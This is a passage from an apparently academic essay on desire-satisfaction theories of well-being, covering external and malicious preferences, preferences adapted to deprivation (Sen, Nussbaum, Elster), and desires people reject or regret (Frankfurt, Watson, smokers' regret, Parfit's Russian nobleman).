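Utilitarians give everyone's preferences equal weight because they think nobody is entitled to more consideration than anyone else. A Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied believes the opposite. Dworkin's main argument is that utilitarians contradict themselves if they say both that justice requires us to oppose the Nazi's view and that we should try as hard to satisfy the Nazi's preference as any other.

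Chang doubts this is strictly a contradiction. A utilitarian could think a political view is false, campaign against it, and still count the disappointment of people who hold it. But her policies would then partly depend on how popular the false view was. She would make some people worse off to please others whose opinions she thought mistaken.

Neither the vote nor the Nazi's preference shows that people gain nothing when their external preferences are satisfied. Vic, for example, may be delighted that Sarah is playing chess. Dworkin's distinction also doesn't separate the preferences that benefit people from those that do not. Chang complains that Dworkin would ignore even an environmentalist's preference for recycling her own rubbish if it rested on her moral views. A planner who followed this rule would conclude that recycling doesn't benefit her, and so would have some reason to get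 her to do less of it. Yet she may care about recycling more than about most of her pleasures. Dworkin's argument is about what a government may fairly count, so it leaves open whether satisfying such a preference is good for her.

### Harsanyi's exclusion of sadism, envy and malice

Harsanyi thought that a person's own preferences were the ultimate criterion of what was good for them. But according to Chang, he excluded "antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from social utility, the total that he wanted society to maximise. He did so because he thought utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone. My goodwill towards Xavier may oblige me to help him find a job, but it cannot oblige me to help him hurt Yvonne out of spite. Harsanyi said that a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but that the hostile part of his personality does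 not.

Critics can object that this brings a moral judgement into a theory of welfare. If preferences alone determine what is good for Xavier, and he wants above all to see Yvonne humiliated, her humiliation should be very good for him. Calling the preference antisocial condemns it morally but gives no reason to think Xavier gains nothing when it is satisfied.

The objection succeeds against anyone who uses the exclusion to show that malice does not benefit the malicious. But Harsanyi applied the exclusion to social utility, a standard for deciding what society should do, where a moral judgement is unsurprising. He could consistently say that Yvonne's humiliation would benefit Xavier and that society should give this benefit no weight. However, social utility would then no longer be the sum of how well off everyone is, and Harsanyi would have to stop judging outcomes by welfare alone.

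The exclusion also fits badly with Harsanyi's own 1953 argument for utilitarianism. He asked what principles self-interested people would choose if they did not know which person they would turn out to be. They might be the sadist or the victim. The legal philosopher Eric Rakowski argued that excluding external preferences abandons the idea behind utilitarianism, and he seems to be right about this version of the idea. A self-interested person who did not know whether she would be Xavier would have no reason to ignore his satisfactions. Chang answers that we can base utilitarianism on equal concern for everyone instead, but people who find the 1953 argument convincing have to choose between it and the exclusion.

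Excluding malicious preferences can leave out real harm if we also refuse to count the suffering that comes with them. An envious man may lie awake every night, miserable because his brother has become rich. He wants his brother to lose the money, and most of us would say that this wish should not count against the brother. But the man's misery is as bad for him as misery from any other cause.

Chang reports that Harsanyi later went further and agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including kind ones. Many of these preferences are clearly not wrongful, so the reason for excluding them all cannot be that they are antisocial.

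### The stranger on the train

Parfit describes wanting a sick stranger to recover. This wish is innocent, so if we doubt that a recovery he never hears about makes his own life go better, our doubt can't come from disapproving of the wish. This makes his example better evidence against the desire theory than the example of the terrorist.

Parfit's Success Theory avoids the problem by counting only desires about one's own life. Heathwood describes a more precise version of this restriction by the desire theorist Mark Overvold. Overvold excluded any desire whose object could be the case at a time when the person didn't exist. The stranger could recover whether or not Parfit existed, so the wish does not count. A woman's wish to play the cello well does count, because she can't play the cello without existing. The restriction also implies that nothing that happens after people die can benefit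 or harm them, which Overvold thought was right.

Sports fans are a problem for Overvold's view. A football team could win the cup even if a particular supporter did not exist, so Overvold would not count her desire for it to win toward her well-being. But she may have wanted this for years, more than most things in her own life, and it is hard to believe that the victory does nothing for her. Harsanyi says that fans' pleasure in a victory comes from having wanted it.

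Overvold could reply that a fan wants to *see* her team win, and she must exist to do that. But if she had to work on the night of the final, she would still want the team to win. Devoted parents raise the same difficulty. A father whose daughter is ill wants her to recover for her sake, and her recovery would be among the best things that ever happened to him.

The restriction also lets in some desires that it seems meant to exclude. Suppose a woman wants to give one of her kidneys to a stranger. She can't do that without existing, so her desire counts, even though she may want to do it entirely for the stranger's benefit. Whether a desire could be satisfied if the person didn't exist is therefore a poor test of whether satisfying it would be good for them.

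Heathwood has suggested requiring awareness instead. On this view, Parfit gains nothing from a recovery he never hears about, but he may gain if he reads about it in a newspaper and still cares. The football supporter benefits when she hears the score. The awareness requirement fits these cases much better than Overvold's restriction, but it implies that a woman whose husband has a secret affair is no worse off if it never affects anything she is aware of. People who believe she is worse off cannot accept the requirement. They could follow the few philosophers who say the stranger's recovery does make Parfit's life go better, or look for some other restriction.

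### Whether anyone can sacrifice their own good

Harsanyi also objected to the old hedonist psychology because it left no room for real altruism. The desire theory allows for altruism, since people can want others to do well for those others' sake. But Overvold argued that it leaves no room for self-sacrifice. His argument, as Heathwood presents it, runs roughly as follows:

1. An act of self-sacrifice is voluntary and informed, and is not in the person's own best interest.
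2. If an act is voluntary, it is what the person most wants to do.
3. If the desire theory is true, what an informed person most wants to do is in their best interest.
4. Therefore, if the desire theory is true, nobody ever sacrifices themselves.

People clearly do sacrifice themselves, so something must be wrong with the theory or with the argument. One repair is to leave out desires that aim at other people's good. Sidgwick did this when he considered only what a man desires for himself and "not benevolently for others". Mill, in weighing pleasures, set aside preferences that came from a feeling of moral obligation. But these exclusions also leave out the desires of a father whose daughter recovers, and of someone who has spent her life campaigning for an innocent prisoner's release and finally sees him freed.

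Heathwood's own answer, as in the runaway trolley case, is that people can prefer an outcome that contains less satisfaction for them. The mother who takes a second job to pay for her child's schooling is again an example. If her desire for the child to be educated has intensity 10, and the job frustrates desires to rest, see friends and read with a total intensity of 16, she scores 10 − 16 = −6 if she takes the job and 16 − 10 = 6 if she does not. She knows this and still prefers to take it, because she cares about more than her own score. On a theory that adds up her satisfied and frustrated desires, she has made a real sacrifice.

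This answer works, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose another mother is in the same position except that her desire for her child to be educated has intensity 20. She scores 20 − 16 = 4 if she takes the job and 16 − 20 = −4 if she does not. The theory therefore implies that the more devoted mother sacrifices nothing, although she works the same hours and is just as tired. Some parents say that such things were no sacrifice, but others would say that they gave up a great deal and were glad to, and the theory implies that these parents are mistaken.

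Mariqueo-Russell also thinks desire theorists can allow for self-sacrifice. He argues that desires do not always motivate people in proportion to their strength. If so, someone can voluntarily act on a weaker desire and end up worse off, as measured by her own desires. People who act from a sense of duty may well do this.

Robert Adams pointed out that people also make sacrifices that help nobody. A prisoner might accept months of solitary confinement rather than grovel to a guard, because he thinks grovelling would be beneath him. If only genuine attraction counts, as Heathwood proposes, a prisoner who refuses grimly, wishing his conscience would let him give in, gets nothing out of refusing. But if the thought of standing firm inspires him, he gets something he cares about, though it may not make up for what he suffers.

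### Sympathy and commitment

Amartya Sen distinguished two ways that concern for others can affect people's choices. As Chang explains it, *sympathy* works by affecting a person's own psychological welfare, while *commitment* comes from their moral or political convictions. Suppose two neighbours each give £50 to a famine appeal. Pictures of hungry children have upset Anna, and she feels better once she has given. Beth is not upset and doesn't expect to feel any better, but she believes people with money to spare ought to help.

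Both would rather give the money than keep it. An economist who infers their welfare from their choices would conclude that both are better off for giving. This may be true of Anna, but Beth probably thinks that she is £50 poorer and has gained nothing for herself. She is not mistaken about the appeal or her own feelings, so more information would not make her prefer what is better for her.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng relies on a similar distinction when he says that preference and welfare can diverge because people care about others in ways that do not affect their own feelings. He argues that social evaluation should ignore such concern, whether kind or malicious. If the famine appeal feeds a child, we should count the benefit to the child, but we would count it twice if we also treated Beth's wish for the child to eat as part of her welfare.

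A strict desire theorist could insist that Beth benefits too, since she wanted the child to eat and the child did. That is hard to believe if she never learns what happened to her money, for the same reason it is hard to believe that Parfit benefits from the stranger's recovery. It is easier to believe that a donor benefits if she follows the news from the famine and would be heartbroken if the aid failed.

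Malicious preferences are therefore less useful to critics of the desire theory than innocent ones. We may be appalled that the terrorist gets what he wants and refuse to give his wishes any weight, but he wants it for his own satisfaction and may well be satisfied. Beth's preference is admirable, but satisfying it may do her no good. A selfish person's preferences are often better evidence of what would benefit him than a conscientious person's are of what would benefit her.

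## Preferences adapted to deprivation

Some people want little for themselves because they have never had much chance of getting more. Gabriel takes this point from the economist Amartya Sen, whose *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) argues that people who have long gone without may be used to inequality, unaware that society could change, or resigned to their fate. It makes sense for them to enjoy the small pleasures they have and to want only what seems feasible, because this saves them from disappointment.

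When people adapt their preferences to deprivation, measuring their well-being by their satisfied desires hides what they lack. A farm labourer who wants two meals a day and gets them may have everything she wants, while her landlord longs for a second house. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that critics often use the same argument against measuring well-being by happiness, since someone who expects little may also be cheerful with little.

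Some writers had observed that a rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, might not understand the question or might answer for her whole family. They concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such societies. Sen replies that illness and hunger are bad for a woman even if she does not think of her welfare as separate from her family's, and that failing to see it as separate can help to keep her hungry.

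He explains this with the theory of bargaining. The mathematician John Nash proposed that two people who gain by cooperating should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a couple can grow 10 kilos of rice together and none apart. If the wife gets x kilos and each of them cares only about their own share, the product is x(10 − x), which is largest when x = 5. Now suppose that she counts every kilo her husband eats as worth a third of a kilo to herself. The product becomes

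[x + (10 − x)/3] × (10 − x),

which is largest when x = 2.5. Her share falls by half, although she needs as much food as before. Sen doesn't commit himself to Nash's formula. He claims only that people who attach less value to their own well-being tend to get a worse deal.

His evidence that women lose by such arrangements does not depend on asking them what they want. India in the 1980s had about 93 women for every 100 men, whereas Africa had 102. With Africa's ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. A desire theorist can agree that neglect harms the people it kills, because they lose everything they would have gone on to want and get. The theorist has more difficulty saying what is wrong when neglected people survive and don't complain.

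### Widows and widowers after the Bengal famine

A year after the Bengal famine of 1943, researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people in an area near Calcutta to rate their own health. Sen later drew attention to the answers. According to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, quoted in course notes from Pomona College, 45.6 per cent of the widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, none of whom chose "indifferent". Yet Indian widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition.

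This is not direct evidence about preferences, because the institute asked people how healthy they were, and a widow could call herself well and still want more to eat. The notes from Pomona College also raise the possibility that the women had other priorities and were not mistaken about what they needed.

Nussbaum also infers the widows' true condition from what was generally true of Indian widows, and cites no medical examinations of the people surveyed. The widowers may have had real complaints. More recent figures for Indians aged 25 to 59 show that the risk of death among widowed people, relative to married people of the same sex, is slightly higher for men than for women. Even so, a difference in health is unlikely to explain why the widowers were eighteen times as likely as the widows to report a problem.

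Comparisons between Indian states support Sen's reading. People in Kerala, who live longer than most Indians, report more illness than the national average, while people in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh report much less. Those with schools and doctors nearby probably learn to notice when they are unwell. Deprived people therefore probably under-report their illnesses, but someone who does not realise she is ill may want to be healthy as much as anyone.

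### Putting up with something and no longer minding it

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their husbands to the police.

Jayamma worked at a brick kiln, where the women did heavier work than the men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children, and she also did all the housework. She did not protest, because she thought this was just how things were.

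Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in a desert village without a reliable supply of clean water, near Mahabubnagar in Andhra Pradesh. They had not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy until a government programme raised their awareness. Now they were demanding clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker, and would not have chosen to return to their old way of life.

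Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, complains that Nussbaum never clearly explains what an adaptive preference is. The complaint seems fair, because the situations of the women Nussbaum describes differ in ways that matter. If Vasanti thought the abuse in her marriage was bad, she presumably still wanted it to stop, even though she had come to expect less. Her marriage then frustrated that desire every day, so a desire theorist can say that it was bad for her.

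An observer who inferred Vasanti's preferences from her behaviour would conclude, perhaps correctly, that she preferred staying to leaving. If leaving would have meant having no home and no income, she had good reason to prefer staying, and satisfying this preference was better for her than frustrating it. The problem was that her options were poor. Forcing her to leave with nowhere to go could have made her worse off, whereas a refuge and a job would have let her act on what she had wanted all along.

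The philosopher Harriet Baber argued in 2007 that the women in Nussbaum's examples are mostly making the best of a bad situation. A preference-based theory of well-being can therefore explain why they are badly off, since they would prefer something better and can't get it. Jayamma, for example, would presumably have accepted equal pay if she could have had it without risking her job. Baber's approach also suggests a more respectful description of the women near Mahabubnagar, as rational people who lacked information about what was possible and acted on it once they had it.

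This defence depends on what it takes to prefer something. The commuter prefers the train even when a strike has stopped it. Similarly, a woman might prefer clean water that nobody has offered her, because she would choose it if she could. But she may never have thought about clean water, and so may not be attracted to it. In that case, she has no frustrated desire for it on Heathwood's narrower theory, which counts only what genuinely appeals to people. The theory can still count the fever that dirty water gives her, and her wish to see her children grow up. It less easily accounts for losses that cause no such suffering, such as never having learned to read.

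### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known account of how such preferences form. The title refers to the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster describes adaptation as a process that happens without the person's awareness. It relieves the tension of wanting what one can't have, but the fox does not choose it and would probably deny that the height of the vine affected his opinion.

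If we read the fable literally, the fox falsely believes that the grapes are sour, and anyone could correct him by giving him one to taste. A purer example of an adapted preference would be a fox who admitted that the grapes were sweet but no longer cared for sweet things, because no fact about grapes would change his mind.

Elster proposed a condition that a person's preferences should meet if they are to count as autonomous. Let P₁ be her preferences when one set of options is open to her, and P₂ her preferences when a different set is open. There should then be no two things x and y for which

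x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

Suppose a woman prefers village life while the only road to the city is closed, but prefers city life as soon as it opens. Her preferences violate the condition because they reverse when her options change. If she changed her mind after a month in the city, she might instead have learned something about city life. Elster distinguishes learning from adaptation partly by whether the change lasts. Someone who has learned that she likes the city will still like it after the road closes again, while someone who has merely adapted will go back to preferring the village.

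People can also adjust their aims deliberately. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised his students to want things to happen as they do happen. A runner with a ruined knee might follow this advice by deciding to care about swimming, while knowing why she gave up running. Elster thinks such character planning is compatible with autonomy. He also observes that it tends to raise a person's opinion of what she can have, whereas the fox in the fable thinks less of the grapes because he can't reach them.

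The contrast between preferences people shape deliberately and those that form unnoticed is useful for judging whether people are in control of their preferences, but much less useful for judging what benefits them. Two prisoners might both stop wanting to go outside, one by training himself not to want it and the other by gradually losing interest without noticing. If lack of sunlight and exercise is bad for the second prisoner, it is bad for the first one too. Many preferences that form unnoticed also benefit people, such as a liking for the food they grew up with.

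### Whether its cause discredits a preference

The argument from adaptation against preferences can be set out like this:

1. A lack of options caused the person's preference.
2. A preference with that cause does not indicate what is good for the person.
3. Therefore, satisfying the preference need not benefit the person.

The second premise is too broad. A girl who grows too tall for ballet takes up rowing and comes to love it. A couple who can't have children become devoted to their nieces. In each case a lack of options caused the preference, but the rower's love of rowing still seems to be a sign that rowing is good for her. Everybody's preferences form among a limited range of options, so if limits alone discredited preferences, they would discredit nearly all of them.

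Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner relies on the person's own appraisal to tell the good ones from the bad. If a rower thinks about how she came to row and is glad that she wants to, her preference is worth acting on. A man who realises that he talks down university only because it rejected him may decide that his contempt for it deserves no respect.

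Bruckner's test leaves the judgement to the person whose life it is, which is a large part of the appeal of preference theories. But deprivation may affect how a person appraises a preference as well as the preference itself. A woman who has learned that wives should eat last may think carefully about why she wants to eat last and approve of the preference. The test is most convincing for people like the rower, who know enough about other ways of living to compare them with their own.

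A narrower version of the second premise is easier to defend. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is sometimes right, but its reading is never evidence of the temperature, because it would be the same in any weather. Similarly, if someone would have come to prefer whatever was available to her, however bad it was, then her preference is weak evidence of how good that option is. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats preferences as evidence. But it doesn't show that what she prefers is bad for her, just as the stuck thermometer doesn't show that the room isn't at 20 degrees.

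The constitutive claim needs a different test, because on that claim satisfying the preference is itself the benefit, whatever caused it. The hardest case is a person who has adapted so completely that she has no unsatisfied preferences. A desire theorist can still say that she has lost something. On Heathwood's simple theory, and leaving aside the effects on health, a woman who wants clean water with an intensity of 5 would score:

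- −5 if she goes on wanting it and never gets it
- 0 if she stops wanting it
- 5 if somebody digs a well and she gets it

Giving up the desire is therefore better for her than longing in vain, but worse than having the water. On this theory, as on Sen's view, she is missing something even though she has no complaint. Nussbaum quotes a story by Rabindranath Tagore in which a woman explains how giving up a desire can spare someone pain. A doctor is upset by the dirty women's quarters of her house and assumes that they cause her constant pain. She writes that they hardly ever did, and that living in total neglect may hurt less than resenting an injustice one can't change.

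Desire theorists who follow Fehige hold that satisfying a desire only prevents harm. They cannot explain the loss in this way, because their three scores would be −5, 0 and 0. On their view, persuading the woman not to want clean water would do as much for her as digging the well.

Heathwood's theory has trouble with people who come to want what they have, rather than just stop wanting what they lack. Suppose a government cannot afford to build schools and instead persuades villagers to cherish a life without reading. If they become as strongly attracted to that life as they would have been to books, and none of their other desires are frustrated, the theory implies that the campaign did them as much good as the schools would have. This is a more realistic version of the billionaire's offer. Some defenders will accept the result, since the villagers really do love their lives. Critics who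 think the villagers lost something that mattered to them can use the case as a counterexample, but only if they believe that reading is good for people whether or not they want it.

### Satisfaction with a disabled life

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that people are too quick to explain away contentment as adaptation. Many disabled people say that they are satisfied with their lives and would not prefer to be non-disabled. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with serious and persistent disabilities, 54.3 per cent described their quality of life as good or excellent. Many outside observers found this paradoxical. Adaptation is an easy explanation, since these people may merely have reconciled themselves to a bad situation.

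Barnes objects that this explanation is circular. We can dismiss someone's satisfaction as adaptation to something bad only if we already have reason to think that thing is bad. If the reason is that non-disabled people would hate to be disabled, their preference is open to the same suspicion, since theyformed it around the bodies they have. A deaf woman may prefer being deaf while a hearing woman prefers to hear. If each would have had the other's preference in the other's place, then by Elster's condition neither has a better claim to autonomy.

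Barnes compares disability with being gay in a society hostile to gay people. A gay man may have a harder life because of that hostility and still prefer to be gay. Few people now would say that he must have adapted his preferences to a misfortune. Barnes thinks that disability can make some things worse for a person without making their life worse overall.

Her argument doesn't show that every contented person is right about how well off they are. The women near Mahabubnagar were happy with the changes the government programme brought and did not want to go back, which is good evidence that their earlier contentment was a poor guide. Many disabled people have also experienced both sides of the comparison, because they became disabled as adults. If they say their lives are about as good as before, their testimony deserves more weight than a guess by someone who has experienced only one side.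 Their testimony is not conclusive, because people can misremember how they used to feel, but this applies to all such comparisons, not only those that favour disability.

### Identifying adaptation without disrespect

Nussbaum tries to avoid two extremes in deciding which preferences should guide politics. The first, which she calls *subjective welfarism*, is the view that all existing preferences count equally. She objects that it would leave Jayamma's wages as they were because Jayamma had accepted them. The second, which she calls *platonism*, is the view that what people want is irrelevant to what is good for them. She objects that it ignores what women like Vasanti have learned from experience. Her own list of central capabilities leaves people free to choose how to live. A government that followed it would make sure that a woman could get enough food, but would still let her fast.

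Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), proposed judging preferences more directly, by whether they are compatible with basic flourishing. On her account, a preference is adaptive in the worrying sense if

- it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing,
- it formed under conditions that do not support basic flourishing, and
- the person might be persuaded to change it after examining it and living in better conditions.

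Khader wrote partly for people who run development projects. Her test doesn't flag the rower's love of rowing, because rowing is compatible with flourishing, but it does flag an undernourished woman's preference to eat last. An aid worker can apply the test without claiming that this woman cannot think for herself. She may be giving up some of her food in exchange for her husband's goodwill, and an aid worker who talked to her might find that she needed an income more than advice about nutrition.

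The drawback is that the test needs an account of basic flourishing. If the account treats hearing as part of flourishing, for example, it assumes what Barnes disputes. A committed desire theorist will reject any account that does not depend on what people want. The third condition gives the two sides some common ground, since both can care about what the woman would want in better circumstances.

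Some of the disagreement arises because "adaptive preferences" refers to two different problems. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's interests from those that are a poor guide to what she is entitled to. Gabriel's phrase "really want or deserve" conflates the two. Suppose a wheelchair user doesn't mind that the town hall has only steps, because she has no interest in council meetings. She may be right about her own interests, but the council may still owe her a ramp. A later chapter, *Disability, rationality, and justice*, calls the two kinds "well-being" and "justice" adaptive preferences, and holds that only the first kind is irrational. Planners can therefore set aside some of disabled people's preferences when deciding what is just, without suggesting that those people reason badly.

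Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, also tries to criticise injustice without disrespecting the people who suffer it. She would judge the options a person had rather than the one they prefer. Suppose two women sew at home for low pay, one after turning down several better jobs and the other because her family allowed her nothing else. On this approach, only the second woman's preference is suspect, and calling it suspect doesn't imply that sewing at home is a foolish thing to want.

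This is a good way to find people others have treated unjustly, but it is little help in judging whether they benefit from what they now prefer. The second woman may have come to love sewing as much as the tall girl loves rowing. Her family wronged her by allowing her nothing else, but sewing may still be one of the best things in her life.

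## Preferences that people reject on reflection or later regret

Unlike a woman who has come to love the sewing that her family forced on her, many people are not content with their preferences. Some reject a desire while they still have it, like a smoker who wishes, even as she lights a cigarette, that she did not want it. Others regret a desire only later, like a man who smokes happily for thirty years, then falls ill and wishes he had never started. It is natural to believe both smokers when they say that cigarettes did them no good. But rejection or regret may not always show that a preference was bad for someone, because people also disown desires that others have taught them to be ashamed of, and they sometimes regret a choice only because their tastes have changed.

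### Willing and unwilling addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. He imagines a doctor who treats people addicted to drugs and thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he has no wish to take it. More often, people want a particular desire to move them to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. A student has one if she wants to be moved by her desire to work rather than by her desire to look out of the window.

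Frankfurt describes three people with the same addiction, each of whom will take the drug whatever he thinks about it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. The third addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, and thinks that animals and very young children are wantons too.

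Frankfurt, writing about free will, argued that the unwilling addict can truly say he takes the drug against his will, because he has sided with his desire to refrain. A desire theorist could apply this to well-being by ignoring any desire that the person disowns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the addict's craving has strength 9, his desire to refrain has strength 5, and his wish for that desire to win has strength 3. If all three count, taking the drug scores 9 − 5 − 3 = 1, so it does him a little good, but if the craving is ignored, it scores −8.

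The lower score is easier to believe. But, as Parfit's toothache case showed, a theory that ignores the desires people disown would also have to ignore severe pain. The proposal also gives great weight to the willing addict's approval of his craving, though that approval may deserve very little. Frankfurt admits in a footnote that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake.

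### Watson's objection

Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) turns this admission into an objection by arguing that second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so adding them to a conflict just adds more competing desires. A man might want cake and also want to stick to his diet. He wants the desire to diet to win because his friends admire self-control, but he also wants the desire for cake to win because he admires people who enjoy themselves. He now has four desires instead of two, and he is no closer to knowing which to side with. A third-order desire about which second-order desire should win would raise the same question.

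Frankfurt foresaw the regress and thought that a person could end it by committing himself decisively to one of his desires. Someone who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on his work can say that no further question arises about whether he wants to want this. Watson replied that refusing to consider further questions is arbitrary unless the person has a reason for stopping there.

Watson's own view relies on a distinction between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, yet see no value in doing so, not even a value that other considerations outweigh. According to Watson, a person's values are the aims and principles that they would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, as making up a good and fulfilling life. People usually begin by asking what is worth doing, rather than which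 of their desires they want to win. If an unwilling addict judges that a life without the drug would be better, he will also want his desire to refrain to win, and that judgement will be the reason.

If Watson is right, the addict's rejection of his craving is better evidence about his well-being than another desire would be, because a judgement about which life is better can be correct. This may be awkward for desire theorists, because if something other than the addict's desires makes his judgement correct, his good does not consist in satisfying them. They can reply that the addict is judging which life would satisfy more of his desires. Some people do judge their choices this way, but others think the drug is degrading and would think so however many desires it satisfied.

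Watson doesn't hold that people would be better off without desires that arise independently of their judgement. We value good meals largely because we get hungry, and most of us would think it a loss to feel no hunger and live on tasteless capsules. He also points out that a strong desire can distort a person's judgement while it lasts. Someone who has been drinking may sincerely think another drink is a good idea, although they thought otherwise beforehand and will again the next day.

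People can feel disapproval of their own choices without judging them to be wrong. A woman whose parents taught her that divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving her husband even though she sees no good reason to stay. On Watson's view, her guilt comes from her upbringing and is not evidence of what she values.

### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

A person's considered judgement can also be worse than the desire it condemns. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes, like the adults around him, that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. When two armed men looking for runaways ask whether his companion is white or black, Huck can't tell them the truth. He says "white", and thinks himself weak and wicked for it.

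In *Unprincipled Virtue*, Nomy Arpaly (2003) argues that Huck deserves praise for protecting Jim. During their weeks together, he has come to see that Jim hopes, fears and misses his family just as other people do. This is a good reason not to betray Jim, and Huck acts on it, though he would never call it a reason. Frankfurt's theory implies that the desire to protect Jim is alien to Huck, since he wishes he had not acted on it. Yet most readers think it shows Huck at his best. Scanlon notes that a desire may belong to someone because of its role in their life or its relation to their other desires, rather than because they freely adopted it. Huck's loyalty to Jim fits that description.

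Huck's case concerns right and wrong, but another of Arpaly's examples concerns a person's own good. Emily has always believed that she should do a doctorate in chemistry. After she starts one, she is restless, sad and unable to motivate herself. She thinks these feelings are irrational and that she ought to ignore them, but one day she gives in and leaves. Arpaly suggests that Emily's feelings may have been a response to plenty of evidence that the course did not suit her, evidence she never took into account when she thought the matter over. If so, her desire to leave was a better guide to her own good than her judgement that she should stay.

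Our views about which of a person's desires are really theirs may depend on which desires we approve of. Joshua Knobe and his colleagues have found that when a character in a story rejects one of her own desires, people tend to say that the desire is part of her true self if it is a desire to do something good, and that it isn't if it is a desire to do something bad. Many readers agree that the unwilling addict's craving is foreign to him, perhaps because they already think that drugs are bad for him. If so, his rejection of the craving would add little to what they already believed.

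### Smokers who wish they had never started

Smoking is the best-documented case of people rejecting what they choose. In late 2002, Fong and colleagues (2004), in *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries*, surveyed more than 8,000 adult smokers by telephone in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. About 90 per cent in each country agreed that they would not have started smoking if they had their time again. Fong and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on the view that people maximise their own welfare when they start and continue smoking.

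The answers suggest that people had more than one reason for regret. Regret was more common among smokers who had often tried to quit, felt more addicted, worried about their health or thought that smoking lowered their quality of life. These all concern how smoking affects the smoker. But regret was also more common among people who thought that society disapproves of smoking, and some of them may have felt ashamed or given the answer they thought the interviewer wanted. In 2015, researchers put a similar question to 1,284 American smokers online, and a little over 70 per cent expressed regret.

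The survey also left out people who had already quit. Suppose 100 people start smoking. Fifty later quit without much trouble and don't regret having smoked, while 45 of the 50 who still smoke regret having started. Ninety per cent of current smokers then have this regret, but only 45 per cent of all those who started do. A defender of Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction could say that the 45 took a reasonable gamble and lost, and that some of them are still right to continue. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that smoking turned out badly for most current smokers than that each of them would gain by quitting today.

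People can say they regret smoking without risking anything. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, describes a trial in the Philippines that tested whether smokers would risk their own money to stop. A bank offered randomly chosen smokers a savings account in which they could deposit money for six months before taking a urine test for traces of nicotine. The bank returned their money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

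Eleven per cent of the smokers who received the offer accepted it. After six months, smokers who had received the offer, whether or not they accepted, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer had no effect on those who declined it, it raised the chance of passing among those who accepted by about 3 / 0.11 = 27 percentage points.

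The people who signed up expected to want cigarettes and paid to make it harder to give in, so it is hard to believe that they disowned their desire to smoke only out of politeness. Present bias would explain why they needed the contract. It is less clear why the other 89 per cent refused. Some may have been happy to smoke, while others may have had no money to spare or distrusted the bank. A smoker who wants to quit but expects to fail also has good reason to refuse, since he would lose his deposit and still be smoking. Refusing such a contract is therefore weak evidence that someone is content with what they do.

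### The Russian nobleman

The smokers who signed the contract sided with their present plans against their future cravings. Parfit describes a man who tries to bind his future self when no craving is involved. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks as only his corrupted later self.

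In middle age he does ask, and he says that he releases her from the promise. Parfit contrasts him with a smoker who asks a friend never to give her cigarettes, even if she begs. The friend can refuse because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, as the Sirens' song clouded Odysseus's, but the Russian is calm and in his right mind. Most people think that someone in his position can always release others from a promise they made to him, just as a general who has told his troops to ignore any later order can still order them to retreat. Parfit thinks the wife may nevertheless believe that she owes her loyalty to the young man she married, and that her husband cannot release her on his behalf.

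The wife's promise may bind her whether or not keeping it is good for her husband. As a young man, he wanted to give the land away because he thought it was just, and he might have agreed that doing so would make him poorer and less comfortable. But suppose she decides by what would be best for him. She should then refuse if she counts what he wanted at twenty-five, but consent if she counts what he wants now. Speaking of an earlier and a later self doesn't help her, because she would then have to ask what is best for two people who want opposite things.

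The younger self should not always have his way. Parfit also describes a boy who starts smoking knowing that it may make him suffer greatly in fifty years, and hardly caring. Parfit thinks the boy treats his future self much as he might treat a stranger, and that harming that later self is morally wrong, as harming a stranger would be. The older man has the better claim in this case because he is the one who will be ill.

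### Adding up desires that change

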